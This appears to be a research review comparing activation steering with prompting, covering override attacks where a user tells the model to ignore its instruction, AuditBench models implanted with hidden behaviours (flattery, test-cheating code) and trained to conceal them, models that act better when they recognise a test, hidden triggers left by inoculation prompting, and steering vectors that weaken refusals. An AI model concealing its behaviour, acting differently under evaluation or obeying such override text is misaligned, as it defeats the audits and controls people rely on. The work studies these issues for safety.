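The attack lowered the scores for instructions by between 44% and 83%, but the RePS vector's scores by only 21% and 24%. A vector trained in the ordinary way gave most of the same protection, so the robustness comes mainly from using a vector rather than from RePS.

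The vectors were already ahead before the attack, though, so some of their lead did not come from resisting users. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strengths using the test without an attack, but did not tune the instructions in a similar way. Formatting rules may also suit vectors better than topics do. The vectors were good at suppressing foreign languages, emojis and exclamation marks, but less good with the past tense, the passive voice and double line breaks.

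Prompting did worse under attack on the 27B model than on the 12B model. Wu and colleagues argue that a model that follows instructions better also follows the user's instruction to ignore the earlier one. If they are right, progress in instruction-following would help prompting on AxBench but hurt it under attack. But the vector's score also fell on the larger model, and on Gemma-2-9B it depended heavily on the layer, with 0.952 at layer 20 and 0.518 at layer 31.

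The other kind of attack filled the context with up to 200 examples of answers that broke the rule. Wu and colleagues tested it on Gemma-3-12B, steering only the last 100 tokens of the prompt and the answer. As the number of examples grew, the vector did much better than an instruction placed before them, but only about as well as one placed after them, the position that had done worst against the direct attack. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't choose a position for the instruction that works well against both, whereas the vector did fairly well against both. An instruction placed after the message also tended to leak into the answer.

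This is good evidence that steering has a real use, but the test favoured the attacker because the instruction was directly beside the user's text. A model trained to prioritise a developer's instructions over a user's might have resisted longer. All four models tested were from the Gemma family.

The emoji result may not carry over to dangerous requests, where cautious system prompts had blocked more jailbreaks than steering did in Stickland and colleagues' tests. A developer could also combine an instruction with a steering vector, which had often given more control than either alone.

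### Auditing models for hidden behaviour

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know whether it has a hidden goal or habit. Asking the model is of little use if it has been trained not to reveal it. Steering changes the activations directly, so it might reveal what questioning can't. Wang and colleagues had claimed that steering already helps in audits of leading models.

A real audit is a poor test of that claim, because nobody knows in advance which hidden behaviours the model has. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore implanted the behaviours themselves. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes tests by cheating. They taught half of the models the behaviour through example conversations and half through documents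 describing it. They then trained every model not to disclose it, using a milder method for half of the models and a stronger one for the rest.

An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator did 16 runs per model with each set of tools. The steering tool showed it an ordinary reply and a steered reply to the same message. The tool's honesty vector came from the single pair of texts that Wang and colleagues had used.

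| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Plain text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with text, and the helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. Without the helper, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it.

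Honesty steering made the investigator perform worse. Steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, so the investigator spent its time on false leads. The vector may have captured confessing more than honesty, since it came from a text in which an assistant confesses. This failure is awkward for an auditing tool because auditors in a real audit don't already know what misbehaviour the model has, so they can't check its confessions against a known answer.

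Sheshadri and colleagues got better results with another vector, which they made by comparing replies that opened with words likely to draw out a confession against replies that opened blandly. It was one of the two strongest tools that used the model's internals, and it beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but it did worse than the text-based tools with a helper. No tool helped much on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On those models, the best tool beat ordinary chat by only 2.1 percentage points.

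*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* later reported 83% to 91% with a new honesty vector, but only on the models trained on documents, which are the easier half. In the original study, plain text completion with a helper had already reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of these models. The two studies weren't run side by side, so small differences mean little. Better steering now seems to match the best text-based tool here, which makes it a useful second method, but it doesn't do a job that prompting can't.

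#### Models that recognise a test

Auditors also face models that recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. Prompting has a weakness here, since telling a model that nobody is testing it could make it more suspicious. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues proposed changing the model's activations instead, so that it acts as it would in deployment.

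Steering can do these jobs only while the model doesn't resist it. A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes "steering recovery" in Llama-3.3-70B, in which the model corrects itself after being steered off topic and returns to the question. Llama-3.3-70B dates from December 2024 and was not a leading model even then, so the post advises anyone whose safety plans depend on steering to prepare for it to fail.

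That warning is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. An answer about closets that drifts into cooking is easy to notice, whereas a vector that makes a test seem like ordinary use need not produce any strange text. The post itself includes a call for better experiments on larger models.

### Keeping a trait out during training

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developer intended, as emergent misalignment shows. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventing this by steering with what they called persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words to produce the two groups of activations, and that the vector is the difference between their means.

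In ordinary steering, a developer subtracts the vector for an unwanted trait while the model runs. Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering, which tries to keep the model from learning the trait by adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. The reasoning is that training changes the weights only as much as it needs to fit the examples, so if the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to.

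In an invented example, a model can fit its training examples only if its activations move 3 units along the direction for sycophancy:

| Shift supplied by the vector in training | Shift the weights learn | Shift left after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 |

In the last row, the model ends up less sycophantic than it was before training. In real training, however, the weights can fit sycophantic examples in ways that don't lie along the vector, and removing the vector leaves those changes in place.

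In the post *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) applied preventative steering to teaching a model new facts and looked for side effects on harmless training data. They recommended the method because it preserves general knowledge, as measured by MMLU.

#### The prompting version

Prompting can do this job too. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples telling the model to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The logic is the same as for preventative steering, but a prompt supplies the trait rather than a vector. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment from reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers) by 75% to 90% in production training.

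Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly in *Inoculation Adapters*. They used nine setups across five model families, each with training data that showed one trait they wanted and one they didn't. In one setup, they trained a model on dangerous advice about extreme sports written in French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned.

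On average across the nine setups, the two methods offered different balances between keeping the wanted trait and losing the unwanted one, and neither was better at both. The confidence intervals were wide. In the setups that tested misalignment, Riché and colleagues reported the best of several versions of each method.

Three of the nine setups bear directly on the claim that steering can do what prompting can't, because in these no prompt could bring out the unwanted trait:

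- In one, the model learned French from text in a cipher that it couldn't write when asked, and Riché and colleagues wanted it to learn the French but not the cipher.
- In another, the trait was hate speech, which the model's safety training made it refuse to produce.
- The last used a base model, which has had no training to follow instructions, and the unwanted trait was sycophancy.

Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these setups, as expected, since a prompt that doesn't produce the trait can't take over from the weights. Preventative steering did well in two of the three. The exception must have been the sycophantic base model, because only Riché and colleagues' own method reduced the trait there, even partially.

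This is the clearest case of steering working where prompting had failed on the same task. It is slightly surprising, because Riché and colleagues extracted their steering vectors using inoculation prompts. A prompt too weak to change what a model writes can apparently still shift its activations in a useful direction, and a developer can then multiply that shift, as Riché and colleagues did with a strength of 5.

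Steering wasn't the best method in these setups, though. Riché and colleagues' own method trains a LoRA on the unwanted trait, attaches it during the main training and discards it afterwards. Versions of this did well in all three hard setups. As on AxBench, a method closer to fine-tuning was more reliable than a single vector. The LoRA method takes more work because it needs separate training data for the trait, but that data can come from a different source than the main task's.

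Riché and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting left behind hidden triggers. Models that seemed well behaved could misbehave again when a later prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if its instruction was the opposite. This is a good reason to look for alternatives to inoculation prompting, but the main results on this problem concern the LoRA method, so they aren't evidence that preventative steering avoids hidden triggers.

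#### What else preventative steering changes

MMLU is a poor measure of whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, so Tang, Murillo and colleagues repeated the method on three models and also measured refusal (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026). They fine-tuned each model on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait's score to 89–100%, and added the matching vector during training at strengths from 0 to 3. The table compares models trained without steering to those trained at strength 3. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, so a lower success rate is safer.

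| Trait and model | Trait score at strength 3 | HarmBench success, no steering | HarmBench success, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

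Preventative steering only partly achieved its stated purpose. On Llama, it greatly reduced sycophancy but barely reduced hallucination. On the larger Qwen model, it left most of the sycophancy in place. The hallucination vector affected refusal far more than it affected hallucination.

The side effect was welcome in this case, because training on hallucinated answers seems to have damaged the models' refusals and the vector may have prevented much of that damage. With sycophancy, the changes were smaller and less consistent. On Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench result didn't change, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU accuracy moved by at most 2.1 points as steering strength changed, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these effects.

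Each result comes from a single run, and Tang and colleagues chose the layers for the 14-billion-parameter model by scaling up from those used in the smaller model, so I would not put much weight on the smaller changes. They also didn't test inoculation prompting, which might have side effects too.

### Side effects of steering while a model runs

The proposed jobs mostly concern safety, so it matters whether steering makes models less safe in ways its users don't expect. Cao and colleagues list several earlier warnings. Korznikov and colleagues found in 2025 that even random vectors and SAE features can weaken refusal. Li and colleagues found that CAA vectors can make a model easier to jailbreak. Xiong and colleagues found the same for vectors meant for harmless purposes, such as making a model answer in a structured data format. *SteeringSafety* (2025), by Siu and colleagues, examines nine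 aspects of safety besides refusal.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether a vector taken from one narrow task could make a model misbehave on many others. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, which earlier work had shown can cause broad misalignment. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 programming requests and averaged the differences in activations to get a vector. They added this vector to the original model's activations at strength 3, over the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer.

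The next table shows how often each version gave a harmful and coherent answer to the requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
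| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

On every model, the vector did more harm than the fine-tuning it came from, and a second benchmark gave the same ordering. The steered answers also contained less stray code, which would make the problem harder to notice. The effect depended heavily on steering strength. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, harmful answers rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37.4% at strength 2.5, then fell to zero at strength 5 because almost nothing the model wrote made sense.

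These results are less damaging to the case for steering than the paper's title suggests. The vector came from a model that Cao and colleagues had deliberately trained on bad examples, and vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect. They conclude that steering isn't inherently unsafe and that the danger depends on how the vector is made. A developer who wants less sycophancy has no reason to build a vector this way, though an attacker with access to the model's activations might have one.

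"Emergent misalignment" may also be the wrong name for what they measured. The term originally described models that gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions but often still refused plainly harmful requests. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests, so the rise in the table may reflect a loss of refusal more than a broad change in the model's character. The earlier findings about random vectors and CAA gave reason to expect such a loss.

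Cao and colleagues mainly compare steering with the original and fine-tuned models, not with prompting. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that prompting can also make a model broadly misaligned when the context contains narrow worked examples. A developer choosing between steering and prompting for a safety job would need to measure the side effects of both on the same model with the same tests.

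## Which replies made predictions, and how they fared

Most of the replies came from people who had already seen steering lose. Wu and colleagues published RePS after AxBench, and Herbster and colleagues published their honesty results after Anthropic's negative ones. Their replies could still be right, but anyone who keeps adjusting a method until it fits known results may find that it doesn't fit new ones. Philosophers of science call this accommodation, as opposed to prediction, and disagree about how much the difference matters.

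### Prediction and accommodation

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, argued around 1970 that scientists rarely drop a theory because of one bad result. They keep its central ideas and change the assumptions around them. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away known results.

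The core idea of activation steering is roughly that adding the right direction to a model's activations controls its behaviour. How the vector is computed, which layer it is added to and how strongly it is applied are surrounding assumptions, so when a vector fails, a proponent can always blame one of them instead of the core idea. Lakatos considered this legitimate if the repaired version then succeeds on new cases.

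Lakatos's student John Worrall thought that the date of a result mattered less than whether someone had used it to build the theory. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general relativity gave the right shift in 1915 without any constant he could adjust to fit it, so the old observation still strongly supported the theory. If he had set a constant to match Mercury's orbit, the orbit would have supported that value but not the theory as a whole. Similarly, finding that layer 26 works best in Llama is good evidence about where to steer Llama, but much weaker evidence that steering works in general, because a search over 80 layers always produces a best one.

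Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) explained the value of prediction through overfitting. Data contain a real pattern and some noise, and a flexible theory can fit both, but the noise will be different next time. For a theory with $k$ adjustable numbers, a standard estimate under certain assumptions is

$$\text{expected fit to new data} \approx \log L - k$$

where $\log L$ measures how well the theory fits the old data after adjustment. Someone who predicts a result can't have fitted its noise, so a successful prediction is a sign that the theory isn't overfitted. But the sign is indirect. If readers know how many adjustments the researcher made and can correct for them, the timing tells them nothing more.

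John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes went further and denied that it matters at all whether a claim was made before the result was known. Suppose two researchers arrive at the same steering method with the same scores, but only one wrote the claim down in advance. The method will work equally well for a user either way, so the timing of the claim seems to be a fact about the researcher rather than the method.

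That is true, but readers seldom know how many variants a team tried before publishing. This matters less when the method is tested on new data, because a method that has fitted the noise in one set of questions will do worse on another. A reply can therefore earn credit either by predicting a result or by presenting a method that still works when rerun on data not used to build it.

### How tuning can inflate a score

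Steering gives researchers many settings to choose from, including layers, strengths and SAE features. Suppose that $n$ settings are equally good, with a true score of $\mu$, but each measured score contains random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest measured score will then, on average, be

$$\mu + c_n\sigma$$

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, $c_n$ is about 1.7 for 14 settings and 2.4 for 72. With a true score of 0.60 and a $\sigma$ of 0.1, the best of 14 settings will score about 0.77 and the best of 72 about 0.84. On new questions, both will fall back to 0.60. A prompt written once and never tuned gets no such boost, so steering with 14 settings could seem to win by 0.17 when the two methods are equally good. Averaging over 500 concepts doesn't remove the error if the researcher picks the strength separately for each concept, because the score at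 each chosen strength tends to be too high.

AxBench uses separate instructions for tuning and testing, so tuning doesn't inflate the reported score. It can still produce poor settings. Bao and colleagues, for example, tuned their AxBench settings on a development set of only three concepts, which may have made their vectors perform worse than they could have.

The split can't prevent a slower kind of overfitting, in which researchers develop one method after another for the same benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte normally trained their PSR models with a penalty that stops the steering from switching off at every token. They dropped the penalty for AxBench because it had lowered performance in tuning experiments. This was sensible, but they were adapting their method to the benchmark on which it then beat prompting. Their persona tests were cleaner because they tuned on apathy and humour and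 reported results for three other traits.

This objection applies less to Arad and colleagues' filter for SAE features. They knew that SAEs had done badly overall, but they calculated each feature's output score without using its AxBench score. Using the output scores to pick out the features that would do better was therefore a real prediction in Worrall's sense, and it came true.

### The Gemini project

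The clearest case of proponents testing their own hypotheses came from Google DeepMind. Alexander Turner, who had led one of the founding papers of 2023, and Mark Kurzeja described the project in 2025. They had investigated three hypotheses about Google's Gemini models:

- Steering improves performance beyond what fine-tuning and few-shot prompting achieve.
- It needs fewer trained numbers and fewer examples than other methods.
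- It lets developers respond faster to new problems, such as a new jailbreak.

CAA had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that this success didn't transfer to Gemini 1.5. The team therefore used BiPO (which they called BiDPO), the earlier preference method that RePS was meant to improve on. They trained a vector on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, so that adding it made the right answer more likely and subtracting it made the wrong answer more likely. The many-shot prompt used the same 256 questions as worked examples.

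| Method | Gemini 1.5v1 Flash | Gemini 1.5v2 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| Trained vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| 256 worked examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |
| LoRA and vector together | 93.3% | no gain over LoRA |

On the first version, the vector added 16 percentage points and many-shot prompting added 4. Other results also favored steering. Some vectors gained about 11 points while preserving performance on a range of multiple-choice ability tests. One training step on a single question raised the score by more than 10 points. When the model wrote its own answers, a judge preferred the steered version 56.6% of the time. An internal client also strongly preferred steered models to models with a system prompt.

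The evidence that steering beats fine-tuning was already weaker. LoRA fine-tuning did slightly better than the steering vector, and adding the vector to LoRA gained 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.7.

With Gemini 1.5v2, nearly all the promising results reversed. The vector now did worse than many-shot prompting and LoRA. Training it on a single question no longer produced a significant gain, while LoRA gained 13 points from 16 examples. The vector also slightly worsened the answers that the model wrote itself, which the team confirmed by rating pairs of answers blind. The internal client received a new vector for this model but now strongly preferred the system prompt.

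One of the earlier successes was the result of a labelling error. Steering had seemed to raise accuracy from 25% to 56% on part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, but the team then discovered that the right and wrong answers had been swapped. At best, the vectors had left performance on HaluEval unchanged. Turner and Kurzeja also came to regard the multiple-choice versions of HaluEval and TruthfulQA as low-quality datasets, and thought the vector might have learned simple patterns in TruthfulQA instead of truthfulness.

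The vector worked about as well on both versions of the model, raising TruthfulQA scores by 16 points on the first and 17.6 on the second, while the gain from many-shot prompting rose from 4 points to 20. The first version was bad at learning from examples in its prompt, and Turner and Kurzeja wrote that they could have saved a lot of time by noticing this. Steering's early lead therefore came mostly from a weak baseline, even though the team's prompt had hundreds of examples. A developer who finds that steering beats prompting on one model should repeat the comparison after each upgrade.

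The first hypothesis failed on the newer model. Much of the second failed too, because LoRA also needed few examples, although the vector still had far fewer trained parameters than a LoRA. Turner and Kurzeja reported no direct test of the third hypothesis. The project ended because the method didn't beat the stronger baselines.

Turner later wrote that he had lost a bet over this research direction. He acknowledged that the view of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had been sceptical of steering, had predicted the outcome more strongly than his own.

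#### The remaining hope for conditional steering

Turner and Kurzeja remained excited about conditional steering with preference-trained vectors, particularly for correcting specific failures. When the first version of the model reasoned step by step, the vectors slightly improved its TruthfulQA score but lowered its MMLU score, so the two concluded that a vector in a real product would have to switch on only when needed.

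They don't appear to have published a test of this idea, but other researchers have tested parts of it. One version of Herbster and colleagues' selective steering kept most of Llama's general ability. Heyman and Vandeputte's PSR also adjusts the steering strength for each token, but neither team trained its vectors on preferences. RePS does train on preferences, but it applies the vector whether or not the model needs correcting. These results make conditional steering look more promising than it did in 2025, but they don't show that it would have beaten the stronger prompts on Gemini 1.5v2.

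### Forecasts about honesty steering

When Herbster and colleagues presented their honesty results in 2026, they gave a rough probability for each of five claims, which was unusual for a team defending steering.

| Confidence | Claim | Evidence they already had |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | Their two selective methods, with their honesty vector, work very well for audits before release | A large gain on AuditBench |
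| About 80% | Steering only some tokens substantially reduces the loss of ability | Tests on two models and two traits, with one exception |
| About 60% | A vector from the original model still works after realistic fine-tuning | Success on AuditBench's fine-tuned models and on a model with emergent misalignment |
| About 50% | The same vector works on kinds of misalignment they hadn't tested, such as exploiting flaws in a task's scoring | Success on several other kinds of dishonesty |
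| About 40% | The method can run all the time without new calibration or a new choice of layer for each use | Mixed, since the best layer differed between models |

If these probabilities are well calibrated, about three of the five claims should be true. The team was fairly sure about audits, where developers have access to the activations and time to adjust the method to each model, but thought it more likely than not that steering couldn't run permanently without such adjustment.

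The first two forecasts are mostly judgements about results that Herbster and colleagues already had. The third and fourth are more like predictions, because they concern larger changes to the model and new kinds of bad behaviour. Herbster and colleagues noted that the fine-tuning in their tests may have been small compared with a full round of later training.

The forecasts would be hard to score as written, because two people could disagree about whether the same result shows that a method works "very well" or that fine-tuning was "realistic". Even if the claim about audits is true, it might not be a reason to prefer steering, because text-based tools had already reached similar success rates on the same AuditBench models.

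No later study appears to have tested any of the five claims directly. The largest rerun of steering methods in 2026 didn't include either of the team's selective methods.

### Independent reruns

When a team publishes a claim along with its own test of it, the claim becomes a prediction for any new test that someone else runs. By October 2026, several groups had run such tests on steering methods, most often RePS.

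#### RePS on other models and behaviours

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* introduced the SteerEval benchmark, which tests each goal at three levels of detail. At the broadest level, the goal might be an enthusiastic tone. The second level specifies how to express it, such as with celebratory emphasis, and the third requires a particular word, such as "hooray". The benchmark covers 72 concepts across personality, sentiment and language features. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 4 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

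The test was fair to steering in two respects. The team chose the steering strength on separate validation questions, and it trained RePS on pairs of answers written for each concept. The next table shows the published scores averaged over the three subject areas.

| Model and method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
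| Gemma-2-9B, RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruction | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 | 2.90 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, RePS | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RePS | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 | 2.22 |

RePS matched the instruction prompt on broad aims on all three models but fell far behind on exact wording. The plain difference in means also did well on broad aims, with 3.00 on Gemma, but scored almost 0 on exact wording. AxBench's concepts are often narrow, so these results support the complaint that the benchmark shows steering at its worst. But adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its score on broad aims to 3.08 on Qwen and 3.33 on Llama, well ahead of RePS.

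Bao and colleagues used RePS as a baseline for their own method. They copied its Gemma scores from the original paper but trained new vectors for Qwen2.5-32B, where RePS scored 0.947 and prompting scored 1.060. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that the gap had narrowed but not closed. Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vector narrowly beat prompting on this model, but that result still needs an independent rerun.

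#### A rerun that measured more side effects

In the broadest rerun, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including RePS, HyperSteer, FLAS and PSR, on the two Gemma-2 models. They used AxBench's 500 concepts but generated new training data, and they had a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write the steering prompts. Besides the usual ratings, they measured knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, bias, truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks and needless refusals.

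This table gives their results for 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. Changes are relative to the unsteered model. The last column shows how much of the gain in overall score remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
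| Prompt written by DeepSeek | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| PSR, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Heyman and Vandeputte's main AxBench claim held up when Yang and colleagues reran the experiment with new training data and new prompts. PSR at every layer again beat prompting on the overall score, which is good evidence that the original result didn't come only from tuning.

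Counting the other side effects changed the result. On the larger model, PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points but worsened eleven measures of side effects by an average of 12% of their range. No activation steering method brought out the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. The average gives all eleven measures equal weight, which is debatable, so Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. On both models, prompting remained unbeaten in this sense for over 99.8% of those sets. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figure was 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

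PSR produced more of the concept than prompting but did more damage, so a developer who cares only about the concept might still choose PSR. But the result counts against the claim that steering beats prompting overall.

The test may also have been unfair to some methods. Yang and colleagues steered layer 20 in both models, but Wu and colleagues had found that RePS worked better at layer 10 of the smaller one. Yang and colleagues also seem to have trained FLAS on only the 500 test concepts, while Jin and colleagues had to train it on far more before it overtook prompting. And they used one steering strength per method, whereas AxBench tunes the strength for each concept.

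However, they chose that strength using the same questions on which they measured the overall score, and they acknowledged that this may inflate the results. Any inflation should be small, because each strength's average covers thousands of answers, but it favours steering, since the prompts had no strength to tune.

#### Resistance to attack

Later work gave more support to Wu and colleagues' claim that vectors withstand attacks that defeat instructions. They had tested only steering that suppressed a concept. Bao and colleagues tested the reverse, steering towards a concept while the user's message asked the model to avoid it. They compared prompting with their own vectors and with vectors applied to every token, across 50 concepts.

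Prompting resisted the attack least. The most resistant vectors were trained on preferences, like RePS, and applied to every token at full strength. Bao and colleagues were promoting a different method, so they had no obvious reason to favour these vectors. This result is among the best support for any of the replies, since a second team confirmed the claim in a different setting. But the same kind of vector had almost destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, and lowering its strength didn't remove the trade-off between robustness and ability.

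#### Making a test seem like ordinary use

Hua and colleagues' proposal to steer models that recognise a test did worse. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares steering with prompting on a model that produces a marker more often when a scenario seems to be an evaluation. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario wasn't an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset, and steering vectors didn't work as well.

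The wording of the prompt mattered, since a line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect. A "model organism" is a model deliberately trained to show the behaviour researchers want to study. This result weakens the case for steering here, but it isn't conclusive because more capable models may be harder to convince.

#### The original unreliability

The experiments behind the evidence against steering also needed rerunning. Braun and colleagues had found that rewording the examples didn't make the vectors reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering moved between 29% and 43% of the test questions in the wrong direction, depending on the type of prompt. The share ranged from 3% to 50% on individual datasets, so the problem hardly affected some behaviours.

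### The replies compared

None of these teams seems to have publicly registered a prediction before running its first test. In the table below, a claim published with its first test therefore counts as a prediction only for later tests.

| Date | Claim | Stated before its test? | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Steering adds to prompting and fine-tuning on Gemini | Yes, as a working hypothesis | Turner and Kurzeja | Beat prompting on Gemini 1.5v1, failed on 1.5v2 |
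| 2025 | SAE features steer well if chosen by their effect on the output | The filter was, but SAEs' poor results were known | Arad and colleagues; Jørgensen and Hansen | Better steering, still behind prompting; the filter itself helped only modestly in the second study |
| May 2025 | Preference-trained vectors narrow the gap to prompting | Only for the reruns | Wu and colleagues; *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*; Bao and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Narrower gap, but still behind overall; level with an instruction on broad aims |
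| May 2025 | Vectors resist attacks that defeat instructions | Only for the later test | Wu and colleagues; Bao and colleagues | Held in both, with a large loss of ability in the second |
| 2025 | Agreement between examples shows which behaviours will steer | No | Braun and colleagues | Fits the 36 behaviours used to find it; no direct test on new ones |
| 2025 | Steering suits dispositions better than factual roles | No | Bas and Novak | Fits their own data; later evidence gives partial support |
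| 2025 | Adding a trait's vector during training keeps the trait out | Only for the later tests | Chen and colleagues; Riché and colleagues; Tang and colleagues | Worked in two of three setups where prompting couldn't; uneven elsewhere |
| 2025 | Steering can make a model treat a test as ordinary use | Only for the later test | Hua and colleagues; *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* | Prompts worked better than vectors in the later test |
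| 2026 | Better data and layers make honesty steering effective | Five forecasts, partly about known results | Herbster and colleagues | Large gains in their own tests; no independent test of the forecasts |
| May 2026 | Imitating a prompt's effect on activations can beat prompting | Only for the rerun | Heyman and Vandeputte; Yang and colleagues | Held on AxBench, but with more side effects than prompting |

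Bas and Novak fitted their rule about dispositions to results they already had, but SteerEval's data, which played no part in the rule, partly support it. For the two less detailed levels of personality, RePS beat a plain instruction in five of six comparisons across the three models. It won three of six for language features and one of six for sentiment. When the prompt included three worked examples, however, prompting won five of the six personality comparisons. SteerEval has no public figures or other factual roles, so it tests only the half of the rule about where steering should work.
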